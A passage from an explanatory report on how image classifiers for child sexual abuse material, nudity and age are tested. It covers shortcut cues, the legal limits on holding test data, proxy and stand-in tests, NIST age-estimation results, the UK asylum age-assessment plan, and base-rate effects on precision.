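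Filtering made the women generated for "mother" look older, by 12.5 years with CC3M and 8.8 years with LAION-Face. According to the paper's introduction, filtering also made it harder to get young women from the prompt "woman", but the detailed results show no significant change in age for that prompt. The filtered LAION-Face generator produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women.

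Even a perfect detector could cause these losses. It would remove every playground picture with a child in it, and mothers photographed with small children are probably younger than those photographed alone. The losses therefore don't prove that the detector used playgrounds or young women as shortcuts. Creţu and colleagues repeated the experiment with filters that produced fewer false positives. For LAION-Face, the false positive rate fell from 18.1 to 7.8 per cent, while the true positive rate barely changed. The age difference for "mother" shrank to a non-significant 2.9 years, so wrongly removed pictures probably caused much of the original shift. Results for playgrounds remained significantly worse, which is consistent with the filters removing pictures that really contained children.

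On CC3M, however, mothers still looked 13.6 years older, and the generator became significantly worse at generating playgrounds, which had not happened with the original filter. A more direct test would use only pictures without children and compare how often the detector flags those with and without playgrounds.

### Are boundary cases too rare to matter?

A developer might object that a test full of marble nudes or photographs of adults in school-style blazers makes a good detector look bad, because few people upload such images. Majumdar and colleagues' results show how much near-boundary posts can differ from ordinary ones. They scored the same models on 1,000 random posts, 1,000 from verified organisations, and 1,000 that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled posts it had. Human annotators judged 2.7 per cent of the random posts, none of the organisations' posts and 34.6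 per cent of the near-boundary posts to be unsafe.

Gemini 3.5's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of the safe random posts and 11.5 per cent of the safe near-boundary posts. It flagged none from the organisations. Its precision was still higher on near-boundary posts (0.80) than on random posts (0.55) because many more of the near-boundary posts broke the rules, so precision can't be used to compare false-positive rates between the sets.

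The objection is therefore right about overall error rates. To estimate the effect on a platform, the tester must multiply the error rate on boundary pictures by how common they are. If one upload in 200 is a boundary picture and the detector wrongly flags 12 per cent of these, they add only 0.06 percentage points to the share of uploads it wrongly flags. On a platform with ten million uploads a day, that is still 6,000 wrongly flagged pictures a day.

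False alarms can also be common when the test pictures are not specially selected. *DiffusionDB* (2022) reports testing a nudity detector on 5,000 randomly chosen AI-generated pictures. The detector found 97 per cent of the unsafe ones, but more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Newer detectors may do better.

Some people post boundary pictures often. The Guardian interviewed a photographer whose work shows pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding, and who depends on Instagram for all her business. When the reporters ran some of her photographs through the commercial tools, the tools rated them racy, nude or even explicitly sexual. The error rate on the boundary set is more relevant to her than the error rate on a random sample of uploads, which might contain none of her pictures.

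## Building test sets when the target material is illegal to hold

Outside a few authorised bodies, it is a crime to hold the images that a CSAM detector is meant to find, even just to count how many the detector misses. Other testers can still stage photographs in a playroom or collect pictures of marble nudes.

### Who may hold the material

US federal law makes it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and has no general exception for research. It provides a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but that doesn't cover building a test set. Platforms that report CSAM must preserve what they reported for a year, and may keep it longer to help prevent child exploitation.

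Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing of AI models from their possession laws, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that this doesn't protect testers from federal charges. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues there for a narrow federal safe harbour. A bill that had passed the Senate by May 2026 would instead protect approved cloud companies that store such material for police and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

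In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has defences for people who copy the material to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for the intelligence agencies. The Online Safety Act 2023 added one for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Possession is a separate offence with a defence of "legitimate reason", but a researcher would have to prove that reason after being charged. None of these defences gives a university or an AI company permission in advance.

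The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise possession of abuse material "without right". According to its preamble, this wording allows possession by authorities investigating crime and lets states provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes. Who may test a detector on this material therefore depends on national law.

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers of image generators. Nobody is authorised until the government makes regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, and none appear to have been made by early December 2026. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The foundation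 welcomes the change but notes in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that it permits testing without requiring it.

The new power won't do much for detectors, because it covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, not whether it can recognise it. An authorised tester of an image generator might learn what the generator's own filter lets through, but the section gives no clear authority to assemble a collection for testing a separate moderation tool. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Developers of detectors still have to rely on such methods.

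### The missing combination

Many systems divide the task between a part that judges age and a part that recognises explicit content. A developer can lawfully test each part, but only on three of the four possible combinations:

| | Not explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Generally lawful to hold | Generally lawful to hold |
| Child | Generally lawful to hold | Illegal to hold |

Let a be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and n be 1 for an explicit picture and 0 for any other. The average score that the age part gives to each combination can then be written as:

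score = α + βa + γn + δan

The three lawful combinations determine α, β and γ but provide no information about δ, because a and n are never both 1. Suppose the age part scores adults 0.1 in both kinds of picture and children 0.9 in ordinary photographs, and the threshold is 0.5. It passes every lawful test. In the illegal material, it scores children 0.9 and detects them if δ is zero, but scores them 0.4 and typically misses them if δ is −0.5.

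A contextual shortcut could produce this result. If part of the 0.9 score came from classrooms and playgrounds, the score would fall in images without them. The other part of the system has its own δ, because a developer restricted to lawful data can train it only on explicit pictures of adults, so it may have learned features of adult bodies.

The losses compound when the system flags only what both parts flag. If their misses are independent and each part's true positive rate falls from 95 per cent in lawful tests to 80 per cent on the missing combination, the system finds 64 per cent of CSAM. The developer would expect 90 per cent from the lawful tests.

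### Sending the model to the data

An agency that is legally allowed to hold the material can run the test itself and give the researchers only statistics, as the Brazilian police did with RCPD. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes a Polish project that used a similar arrangement to train models as well as test them. The researchers worked with NASK-Dyżurnet, a public agency whose staff classify material reported by internet users. They ran their programs on the agency's isolated server and saw totals but never the restricted pictures.

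The main dataset had 7,688 pictures, and the agency had labelled 4,918 of them as belonging to one of two explicit categories. The other 2,770 were hard cases because people had reported many of them as suspicious and 1,206 contained nudity or mild erotica. The team removed near-duplicates, then repeated the experiment ten times, each time holding back about a fifth of the pictures for testing. They tested only the part that recognises explicit content and planned to leave age to a separate model.

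They compared an end-to-end classifier, which takes the whole picture, with two region-based methods. One found each person, classified each crop with the same network, and gave the picture the most serious label that any crop received. The other looked for intimate body parts. The end-to-end classifier was right 90.17 per cent of the time and the person-based method 89.27 per cent. The body-part detector couldn't classify pictures reliably on its own, because over 9 per cent of the non-explicit pictures showed such parts and some explicit ones did not.

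Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the person-based method scored lower either because the end-to-end classifier used something outside the people, or because the software that found the people missed some relevant content. When they used outlines drawn by the agency's staff, the method's accuracy rose to 89.82 per cent. Poor outlines therefore account for 0.55 points of the 0.90-point gap, and the surroundings for at most about 0.35 points. This is a weak test for shortcuts, though, because the person and the background provide overlapping information, as in the gender experiments. With the crops, one explicit category was also recognised more often and the other less often.

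The team found a clearer shortcut when they ran an early version on ordinary photographs from COCO, which they were allowed to look at. This version wrongly flagged pictures of people eating, close-ups of hands, and scenes with a bed. The researchers blamed the small number of neutral pictures in the training data. After they used more varied pictures in an earlier stage of training, the share of COCO photographs misclassified fell from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent. The server had given the researchers an accuracy figure, but they needed lawful pictures to see what caused the errors.

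A tester could learn much more from the isolated server, including δ. The agency's collection contains adult pornography and non-explicit pictures of children as well as CSAM, and its staff recorded the apparent age of each person in the main dataset. A tester could send an age detector to the server and ask only for the share of pictures it flags in each of the four combinations of age (child or adult) and content (explicit or not). If the detector finds 90 per cent of children in the non-explicit pictures and 70 per cent in the CSAM, its response to age doesn't fully carry over. Staff could also label the type of room, so that the tester can compare pictures taken in similar rooms.

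The tester can also run a concept test by computing a concept activation vector for toys from lawful photographs, sending it with the detector, and getting back the average effect on the child score. This avoids making counterfactual edits to the material, which would create new illegal images.

The totals should be broken down by sex. Girls make up about 45 per cent of the people outlined in the Polish data and boys only 3 per cent, so a detector could miss most of the boys with little effect on its overall accuracy. The published results don't report girls and boys separately.

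### Proxy tasks

Most developers have no such partner and train on a substitute task that uses no abuse material. In *Minimizing risk through minimizing model-data interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call this a proxy task. Examples include estimating age, recognising adult pornography and classifying rooms. Under the paper's protocol, researchers choose the proxy deliberately, rather than settling for whatever data is available, and consult law-enforcement agents throughout.

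Coelho and colleagues applied the protocol to indoor scenes with few-shot classification, in which a model has only a few labelled examples of each category. None of the final model's weights were trained on sensitive data, and they describe its results on a real police dataset as promising. This is evidence that some knowledge of rooms transfers, but not that a detector uses rooms properly, since a scene classifier can correctly identify a bedroom while the detector that receives its output gives bedrooms far too much weight.

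A good score on the proxy task is weak evidence of transfer. Valois and colleagues' scene classifier lost about half its balanced accuracy on police files. The Polish experiments are more worrying because the lawful test ranked two models in the wrong order. Pornography-2K is a public collection of frames from adult pornography and other videos.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on Pornography-2K | Accuracy on the agency's pictures |
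|---|---|---|
| Agency's pictures only | 74.47% | 89.57% |
| Pornography-2K and COCO only | 79.41% | 70.99% |
| Agency's pictures, after training on all the other sets | 81.07% | 90.17% |

A developer with only the lawful test would prefer the second model, which scored five points higher than the first on that test but almost 19 points lower on the agency's pictures. A program that labelled everything explicit would have scored 64 per cent on the agency's pictures, only seven points below the lawfully trained model.

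A shortcut is only one possible explanation for the second model's lower score. Gutfeter and colleagues note that the two collections define explicit content differently and that video frames are repetitive, and either could lower the score. The agency could help distinguish these explanations by reporting the second model's true positive rate separately for adults and minors. A similar fall in both rates would point to the definitions or the style of picture, while a much larger fall for minors would suggest that the model had learned features of adult bodies.

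*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy test can still expose shortcuts within the proxy data. LoRAs are small add-on files that specialise an image generator, for example in one person or style. The team, from AISI, wanted to recognise harmful LoRAs without generating images, and used the apparent age of the people in the training images as a lawful proxy. They trained 300 harmless LoRAs on faces of adults, youths or children. A classifier given only the LoRAs' weights separated the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993.

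The researchers then ruled out two shortcuts. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between photo collections couldn't reveal the age group. They varied the training settings at random, and the same weights predicted those settings no better than chance. Clothing or hairstyle could still differ between the groups. Africa and colleagues trained no harmful add-ons, so the 0.993 applies to age in ordinary faces. They also note that developers of classifiers for AI-generated CSAM rarely disclose their benchmarks, so outsiders have little to compare.

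### A harmless stand-in

Another approach is to test a lawful combination of concepts in place of the illegal one. Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing children from an image generator's training data prevents people from using it to make CSAM. For ethical and legal reasons, they instead tested whether the filtered generators could still produce "a child wearing glasses". Like CSAM, this combines two concepts that a generator might learn separately, and human raters can safely judge the results. They concluded that filtering gave limited protection when a company keeps its model's weights private, and none when it releases them.

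Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in has limits. Whether a generator has succeeded depends on what the person misusing it wants, such as a certain image quality, which is hard to test for. "Sexually explicit conduct" is also difficult to define, they write, whereas nearly everyone can agree on whether a child is wearing glasses. They also discuss how hard it is to get robust evidence about such filters. Ordinary training data contains images of children with glasses, and the filter probably missed some of them, so a generator may not have had to combine the concepts from scratch.

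The experiment tested a filter's effect on generators, but a developer can use the same approach to test a detector. The developer trains an age detector on adults with and without glasses and on children without them, then tests it on children with glasses. Images of children with glasses are lawful to hold, so the developer can measure δ. If the detector finds 92 per cent of the children without glasses and 75 per cent of those with them, it has learned to treat glasses as a sign of adulthood.

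One stand-in shows only how the detector handles glasses, which cover a small part of the face and leave the room unchanged. The developer should repeat the test with larger but equally harmless changes, such as winter clothing, theatre costumes and hospital rooms, and train a fresh copy of the detector each time. If δ is near zero for all of them, the detector probably doesn't depend much on the things that usually appear with children in photographs. If δ varies widely, the developer can't use these tests to predict its value for the illegal material. Even if δ is near zero in every test, the result may not hold for the illegal material, which may differ from ordinary photographs in ways that no harmless set reproduces.

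### Counting only false alarms

The simplest lawful test is to run the finished detector on pictures it should not flag, including the boundary cases that are hard for nudity detectors to classify. This needs no substitute for CSAM, and it can reveal a shortcut, as pictures of beds did in the Polish study. But it reveals only cues that raise the score. If a detector misses children outside playgrounds, the test won't show it, because those misses cause no false alarms.

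A cue can raise the score without changing the false positive rate if the score stays below the threshold. The tester should therefore compare average scores as well as false positive rates, using pictures of the same people in similar rooms with and without a bed. If the difference is large, the tester has reason to ask an agency for the true positive rate on its pictures without beds, where the detector may miss the most.

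Adult pornography with young-looking performers is a natural test of whether a detector mistakes adults for children, but a recent change in British law makes some of it unavailable. Since 6 November 2026, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), it has been an offence to possess pornographic images of sexual activity involving someone who is under 16 or pretending to be. A tester may have a defence of legitimate reason but, as with the older possession offence, has to prove it. Developers in Britain should exclude such pictures or take legal advice before collecting any. Excluding them leaves the false positive rate least certain for young-looking adults, the group a detector is most likely to mistake for minors.

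### The people in the pictures

Holding the material on an isolated server satisfies the law and keeps researchers from seeing it, but the people shown in it may not know that anyone is using it. Gutfeter and colleagues explain the legal limits on access to the material and the wish to spare human reviewers from viewing it, but do not discuss consent. Coelho and colleagues write that circulating the images victimises the children again.

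In a survey of 150 survivors published by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in 2017, nearly 70 per cent worried about being recognised because of the recordings of their abuse. This fear is a stronger reason against letting researchers view the pictures than against letting a program process them on a police server. It doesn't settle whether survivors would accept the automated processing. Some might welcome anything that could help find other children, while others might reject any further use, particularly by a company that sells the resulting detector.

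An agency could consult survivors' organisations before it starts a project, and let identified survivors withdraw their pictures. Withdrawals would make the test only slightly less precise. If survivors withdrew 100 of 4,918 pictures, the standard error of a true positive rate of 90 per cent would rise from 0.428 to 0.432 percentage points. Withdrawals could matter more for small groups, such as boys in the Polish data. In that case, the agency should report a wider margin of error for the group instead of refusing the request.

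## Errors reported from systems in use

Age estimators and detectors of abuse material already affect people, and some of their mistakes have become public. These mistakes are rarely good evidence of a shortcut because they don't come from experiments that change one factor at a time, which are needed to separate the possible causes. For example, if an estimator makes larger errors for girls from one region, it may be relying on something other than age, but their photographs may also be of lower quality, or visible ageing may differ between populations.

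### NIST's continuing test of age estimators

NIST accepts new age estimators throughout the year and runs them on about 11 million photographs from US government files. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the four main sets:

| Set | Photographs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings, often with the head turned or the face badly lit |
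| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police, after an arrest |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices, with a plain background and no glasses |

The application photographs have plain backgrounds, so if an estimator's errors on them differ between groups, rooms and toys can't explain the difference, but clothing, hair and make-up still could.

The latest results date from 6 November 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* compares up to 61 algorithms. On the visa photographs, an algorithm from the company ROC was the most accurate overall, with an average error of 2.3 years. Innovatrics had the lowest error for ages 13 to 17, at 1.45 years. Those photographs all come from consulates in one country, so the same software may do worse elsewhere. New versions can also do worse than old ones for some ages. Shufti's latest algorithm reduced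 the error for people aged 65 and over from 10.3 to 5.9 years but increased it for children from 2.9 to 11.9 years.

Errors also vary with sex and region of birth. For people aged 14 to 30 in the application photographs, Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, gives average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. According to Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, which covers NIST's August 2026 results, the leading algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans. The gaps are shrinking in newer algorithms, but in November even the most consistent one had a difference of 2.0 years between the groups with the highest and lowest average errors.

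Comparing two versions of one company's software helps narrow down the causes. The table shows how often each version estimated that a 17-year-old male in the application photographs was at least 25.

| Region of birth | Neurotechnology, October 2023 | Neurotechnology, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 84% | 10% |
| East Africa | 76% | 12% |
| East Asia | 36% | 37% |
| South-East Asia | 28% | 26% |
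| South Asia | 20% | 20% |
| Eastern Europe | 6% | 6% |

The error rate for West Africans fell by 74 percentage points, while the rates for the four regions outside Africa hardly changed. Both versions of the software processed the same photographs of the same people, so the earlier gap wasn't an unavoidable result of poor images or real differences in ageing. Something in the older version caused most of the gap. It could have been a shortcut, too few African teenagers in the training data, or poor handling of the lighting on darker skin. NIST's "closed box" test measures the software's results, not how it reaches them.

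Age estimators can also make errors without relying on a shortcut. At a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, Christopher Gaul of the German company Cognitec explained that age estimators are biased towards the average age, so they tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Suppose the average age in the training data is 35 and an estimator moves every estimate a tenth of the way towards it. A 16-year-old then gets an estimate of 17.9. If estimates are less certain for faces from one region and the estimator moves those a fifth of the way, a 16-year-old from that region gets 19.8.

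The same bias would lower the estimate for a 55-year-old from that region to 51. If the software instead treated some common feature of the region's faces or hairstyles as a sign of age, it would overestimate the 55-year-old's age too. Plotting the average signed error against age for each region can therefore help a tester distinguish the two explanations, even without access to the software, but it can't identify the feature.

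Image quality has a large effect on some algorithms and almost none on others. For people aged 18 to 24, one Dermalog algorithm had an average error of 3.3 years on application photographs and 5.1 on border photographs, while the errors of one Idemia algorithm were 2.6 and 2.5. Hanaoka and colleagues had not tried to trace these differences to sharpness, exposure or head angle. In the November results for border photographs, Shufti's newest algorithm classified 13.8 per cent of under-age females and 2.9 per cent of under-age males as at least 25. Intellicheck's rates were 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, so a wide gap between the sexes on poor photographs is avoidable.

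NIST's comparison of photographs with and without glasses comes closest to testing a single cue. It used border photographs of the same travellers, and four of the six algorithms in the original 2024 report made larger errors when the travellers wore glasses. Differences between groups of people can't explain this result, because the same people appear with and without glasses. But the photographs may differ in other ways. Glasses also hide skin around the eyes, so an algorithm could make larger errors because it has less evidence of age, even if it hasn't learned to associate glasses with a certain age.

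### Age estimation for asylum seekers

The UK Home Office plans to use facial age estimation from 2027 to help immigration officers decide whether asylum seekers are under 18. It announced the plan in July 2025 and chose Cognitec as the supplier in May 2026. If officials wrongly classify a child as an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention and removal. In *UK* (2026), Human Rights Watch joins 62 other groups in calling for a halt to the plan.

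*Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with WIRED and The Independent, draws on a leaked Home Office report from April 2025. The department had refused to release the report, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. Officials had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence-permit photographs. The report focuses on the best-performing supplier but doesn't name it. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether it was Cognitec.

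That supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. Its average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls under 18 from the region it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports notes that an error of this size could turn a 14-year-old into an adult. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* describes the 4.6 years as a mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, so we can't use it to work out how many girls the software would classify as adults. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025, so a poor result for them matters more than the overall average.

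Lighthouse Reports separately analysed NIST's results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The algorithm classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs as adults, and more than a third of those in the application photographs. Across all the sets, it did so for more than half of West African 16-year-olds but fewer than a quarter of Eastern European ones. It made this mistake more often for boys in the border photographs and for girls in the application photographs. The photographs, or the mix of people in each set, must contribute to this reversal, because a tendency for girls to look older than boys can't explain it by itself.

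One remedy is to raise the threshold, for example by treating everyone with an estimated age below 24 as a possible child. This treats more adults as children, and Lighthouse Reports found that it also widens the relative gap in error rates between groups. West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified as adults at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

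The growing ratio looks like a second fault, but a constant difference in the estimates can produce it. Suppose the estimates for two groups of 16-year-olds follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, one centred on 18.2 and the other on 16.3:

| Threshold | Group centred on 18.2 | Group centred on 16.3 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 53% | 25% | 2.1 | 28 points |
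| 24 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 0.9 points |

The software's bias in favour of one group is 1.9 years at both thresholds. Raising the threshold protects far more children in the disadvantaged group, even though the ratio gets worse. A report should give both the ratio and the difference, since either one alone can mislead.

The Home Office replied that the tool will give officers additional information and will not overrule human judgement. It said that when a person's age is uncertain, officials will treat them as a child until a further assessment. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch objects that people tend to trust a computer's decision over their own (automation bias).

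Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the project. It argued that demographic bias affects every algorithm in NIST's test, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with software of similar accuracy. The Neurotechnology results partly support this, since both versions have large gaps between regions. But they show that a developer can remove most of a gap without new photographs, so image quality doesn't justify leaving a gap in place.

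The software's errors need to be compared with those of human officials, who also often misjudge age. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that 17 per cent of the 1,885 people whom officials assessed as adults between July and December 2025 later turned out to be children. This 17 per cent is the share of supposed adults who were children, whereas the two-thirds in the audit is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software called adults, so the two figures don't show that officials do better. A fair comparison would have officials and the software judge the same people.

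### Separating the camera from the journey

The leaked report contains the start of a useful experiment. For around 500 people, the Home Office had a photograph from their first encounter with officials and another taken months later. The first photographs were routinely of worse quality, and many of the people may also have looked older than usual in them after a dangerous journey. The department's testers could not tell whether image quality or the people's appearance was causing the poor age estimates.

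A tester could find out by photographing volunteers with two cameras on both occasions. Suppose the average estimates for the same people were:

| | Ordinary border camera | Good camera and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Three months later | 20.0 | 18.5 |

The border camera adds 1.5 years to the estimates on each day. With either camera, the estimates fall by 1.0 year over three months. Since everyone is three months older by then, recovery lowers the apparent age by about 1.25 years. These calculations don't require the volunteers' true ages, which are often in dispute.

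The same volunteers could help test for shortcuts. If the tester also photographs them in a plain shirt and in the coat they arrived in, with the same camera on the same day, a change in the estimate would be due to the clothing. Testing for differences between regions requires a separate comparison of people with reliable birth dates, photographed under the same conditions. Any gap that remains could still reflect real differences in ageing, unless other software shows no gap on the same pictures.

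### Wrongful reports and account bans

The most widely discussed wrongful report of child abuse was about photographs of a real child, so the error was not about age. In August 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's medical problem for a doctor. His phone uploaded the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them. The company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story.

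These cases are poor evidence of a contextual shortcut. The pictures did show a child, so a better age estimator would not have helped. A detector that combined a child score with a nudity score could have been right about both and still missed the medical purpose, which may not be visible in a picture at all. Google has people review such flags before it reports them, so a human who saw only the image made the same mistake.

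Later complaints are even harder to interpret. In 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned users for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and had restored several accounts after the BBC contacted Meta. An image detector may have misclassified a photograph, but a platform can also ban someone because of a message, a link to another account or a faulty match with a known file. Without the evidence behind each ban, outsiders can't tell whether an image was involved, let alone whether a detector relied on a shortcut.

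Counting successful appeals doesn't give the false positive rate. Some people never appeal, companies wrongly reject some appeals, and the count leaves out the millions of pictures that the detector correctly ignored. A company could learn more by labelling what appears in the pictures behind all its reversed decisions and comparing them with a random sample of lawful uploads. If toys appear in 40 per cent of the wrongly flagged pictures and 5 per cent of the sample, the company has a good reason to run a controlled test with ordinary photographs of clothed people.

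### When true cases are rare

Precision falls as true cases become rarer, as in the earlier example of one picture in a hundred, and abuse material is likely to be much rarer than that. Let π be the share of images that are true cases. Then:

precision = (TPR × π) / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Suppose one image in 100,000 is a true case, and a detector has a true positive rate of 94 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Among ten million images there are 100 true cases, and the detector finds 94 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the other images. Only 94 of its roughly 10,094 flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct.

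For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.00094 per cent, or one wrong flag in 106,000 images. Showing that a detector is this good takes a very large test. Even if a detector flagged none of 300,000 lawful images, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the FPR would be 0.001 per cent.

Real systems can be much stricter than the example. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that customers of its detection software processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. The software flagged about 5.3 million, or 1.3 in every 100,000. Nearly 1.5 million of these matched known abuse material, and classifiers flagged the other 3.8 million as possible new material. If the classifiers had checked every file with an FPR of 0.1 per cent, they would have produced about 415 million wrong flags, so either the classifiers use a far stricter threshold or customers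 run them on only some files. Thorn doesn't report how many of the 3.8 million flags were correct.

An overall FPR can also hide a shortcut that affects a small group. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrong flags fall on family beach photographs, which make up 1 per cent of the ten million images. The FPR for those 100,000 photographs is then 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, a parent who uploads 40 of them has an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, although the detector's overall FPR is 0.1 per cent.

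### Deliberate avoidance and generated images

A TPR measured on ordinary images holds only if the cues stay as common as they were in the test. The detector in an earlier example found 98 per cent of children where a cue was present and 60 per cent of the others. If nine cases in ten have the cue, its TPR is about 94 per cent, as in the base-rate example. But people who want to evade detection have a reason to avoid whatever a detector relies on, and a contextual cue is easier to do without than the content that makes an image illegal. If the cue disappeared, the TPR would drop to 60 per cent even though the detector had not changed.

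A detector that relies on the intended concept has less of this weakness. Changing the room can remove a shortcut cue while the child is still in the image, but an image altered so that it no longer shows a child is no longer one the detector is meant to find. A shortcut that lowers accuracy only slightly in a test can therefore be a serious fault in use, and the TPR on images without the cue is a better guide to security than the average TPR.

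An image generator can place a person in any setting, so its pictures can break the usual correlations between people and their surroundings even when no one intends it. The pictures may also lack the small traces that cameras leave. A detector trained only on photographs may miss generated pictures for either reason, so its developer should test it on lawful ones both with and without the usual surroundings.

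### Limiting the harm

For known material, hash matching avoids the problem of cues. It compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of files that trusted organisations have already verified, so it doesn't have to recognise a child or a room. It can't find new material, including newly generated images, so platforms still need classifiers. Matching also lowers the classifier's precision, because fewer true cases are left for it to find. If hashes identify 60 of the 100 true cases in the earlier example, the classifier finds about 38 of the remaining 40 but still produces 10,000 wrong flags, so its precision falls to 0.4 per cent. The two methods together still find more cases than either would alone.

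Human review can remove most of those wrong flags. If a reviewer of the original 10,094 flags confirms 95 per cent of the true cases and clears 99 per cent of the wrong ones, about 89 true cases and 100 wrong flags remain, so 47 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would raise this to about 99 per cent, but only if the two make independent mistakes. Both may misjudge the same medical photograph, or rely on the same toys when they estimate an age. Reviewers should therefore record their first judgement without seeing the detector's score or each other's answers. A person facing a report or a ban also needs a way to supply facts that the image lacks.

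Before each release, the developer should also measure the TPR on lawful proxy images without the suspected cue and set a minimum for it. A high average should not compensate for a failure on this set. If children in offices are much harder to detect than children in playrooms, the developer can add more pictures of children in adult settings to the training data and repeat the test.

Deciding how much of this to publish is hard, because a table of cues and missed detections would help people avoid the detector. But secrecy can also hide errors from the public, which learned of the 4.6-year error for sub-Saharan African girls only through a leak. The developer can give the full results to regulators and approved researchers, and publish the test method, the number of images and the lowest TPR without naming the cue. A government or company has little reason to withhold error rates by age,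 sex and region, because they don't reveal which cue to avoid and NIST has published such figures for years.
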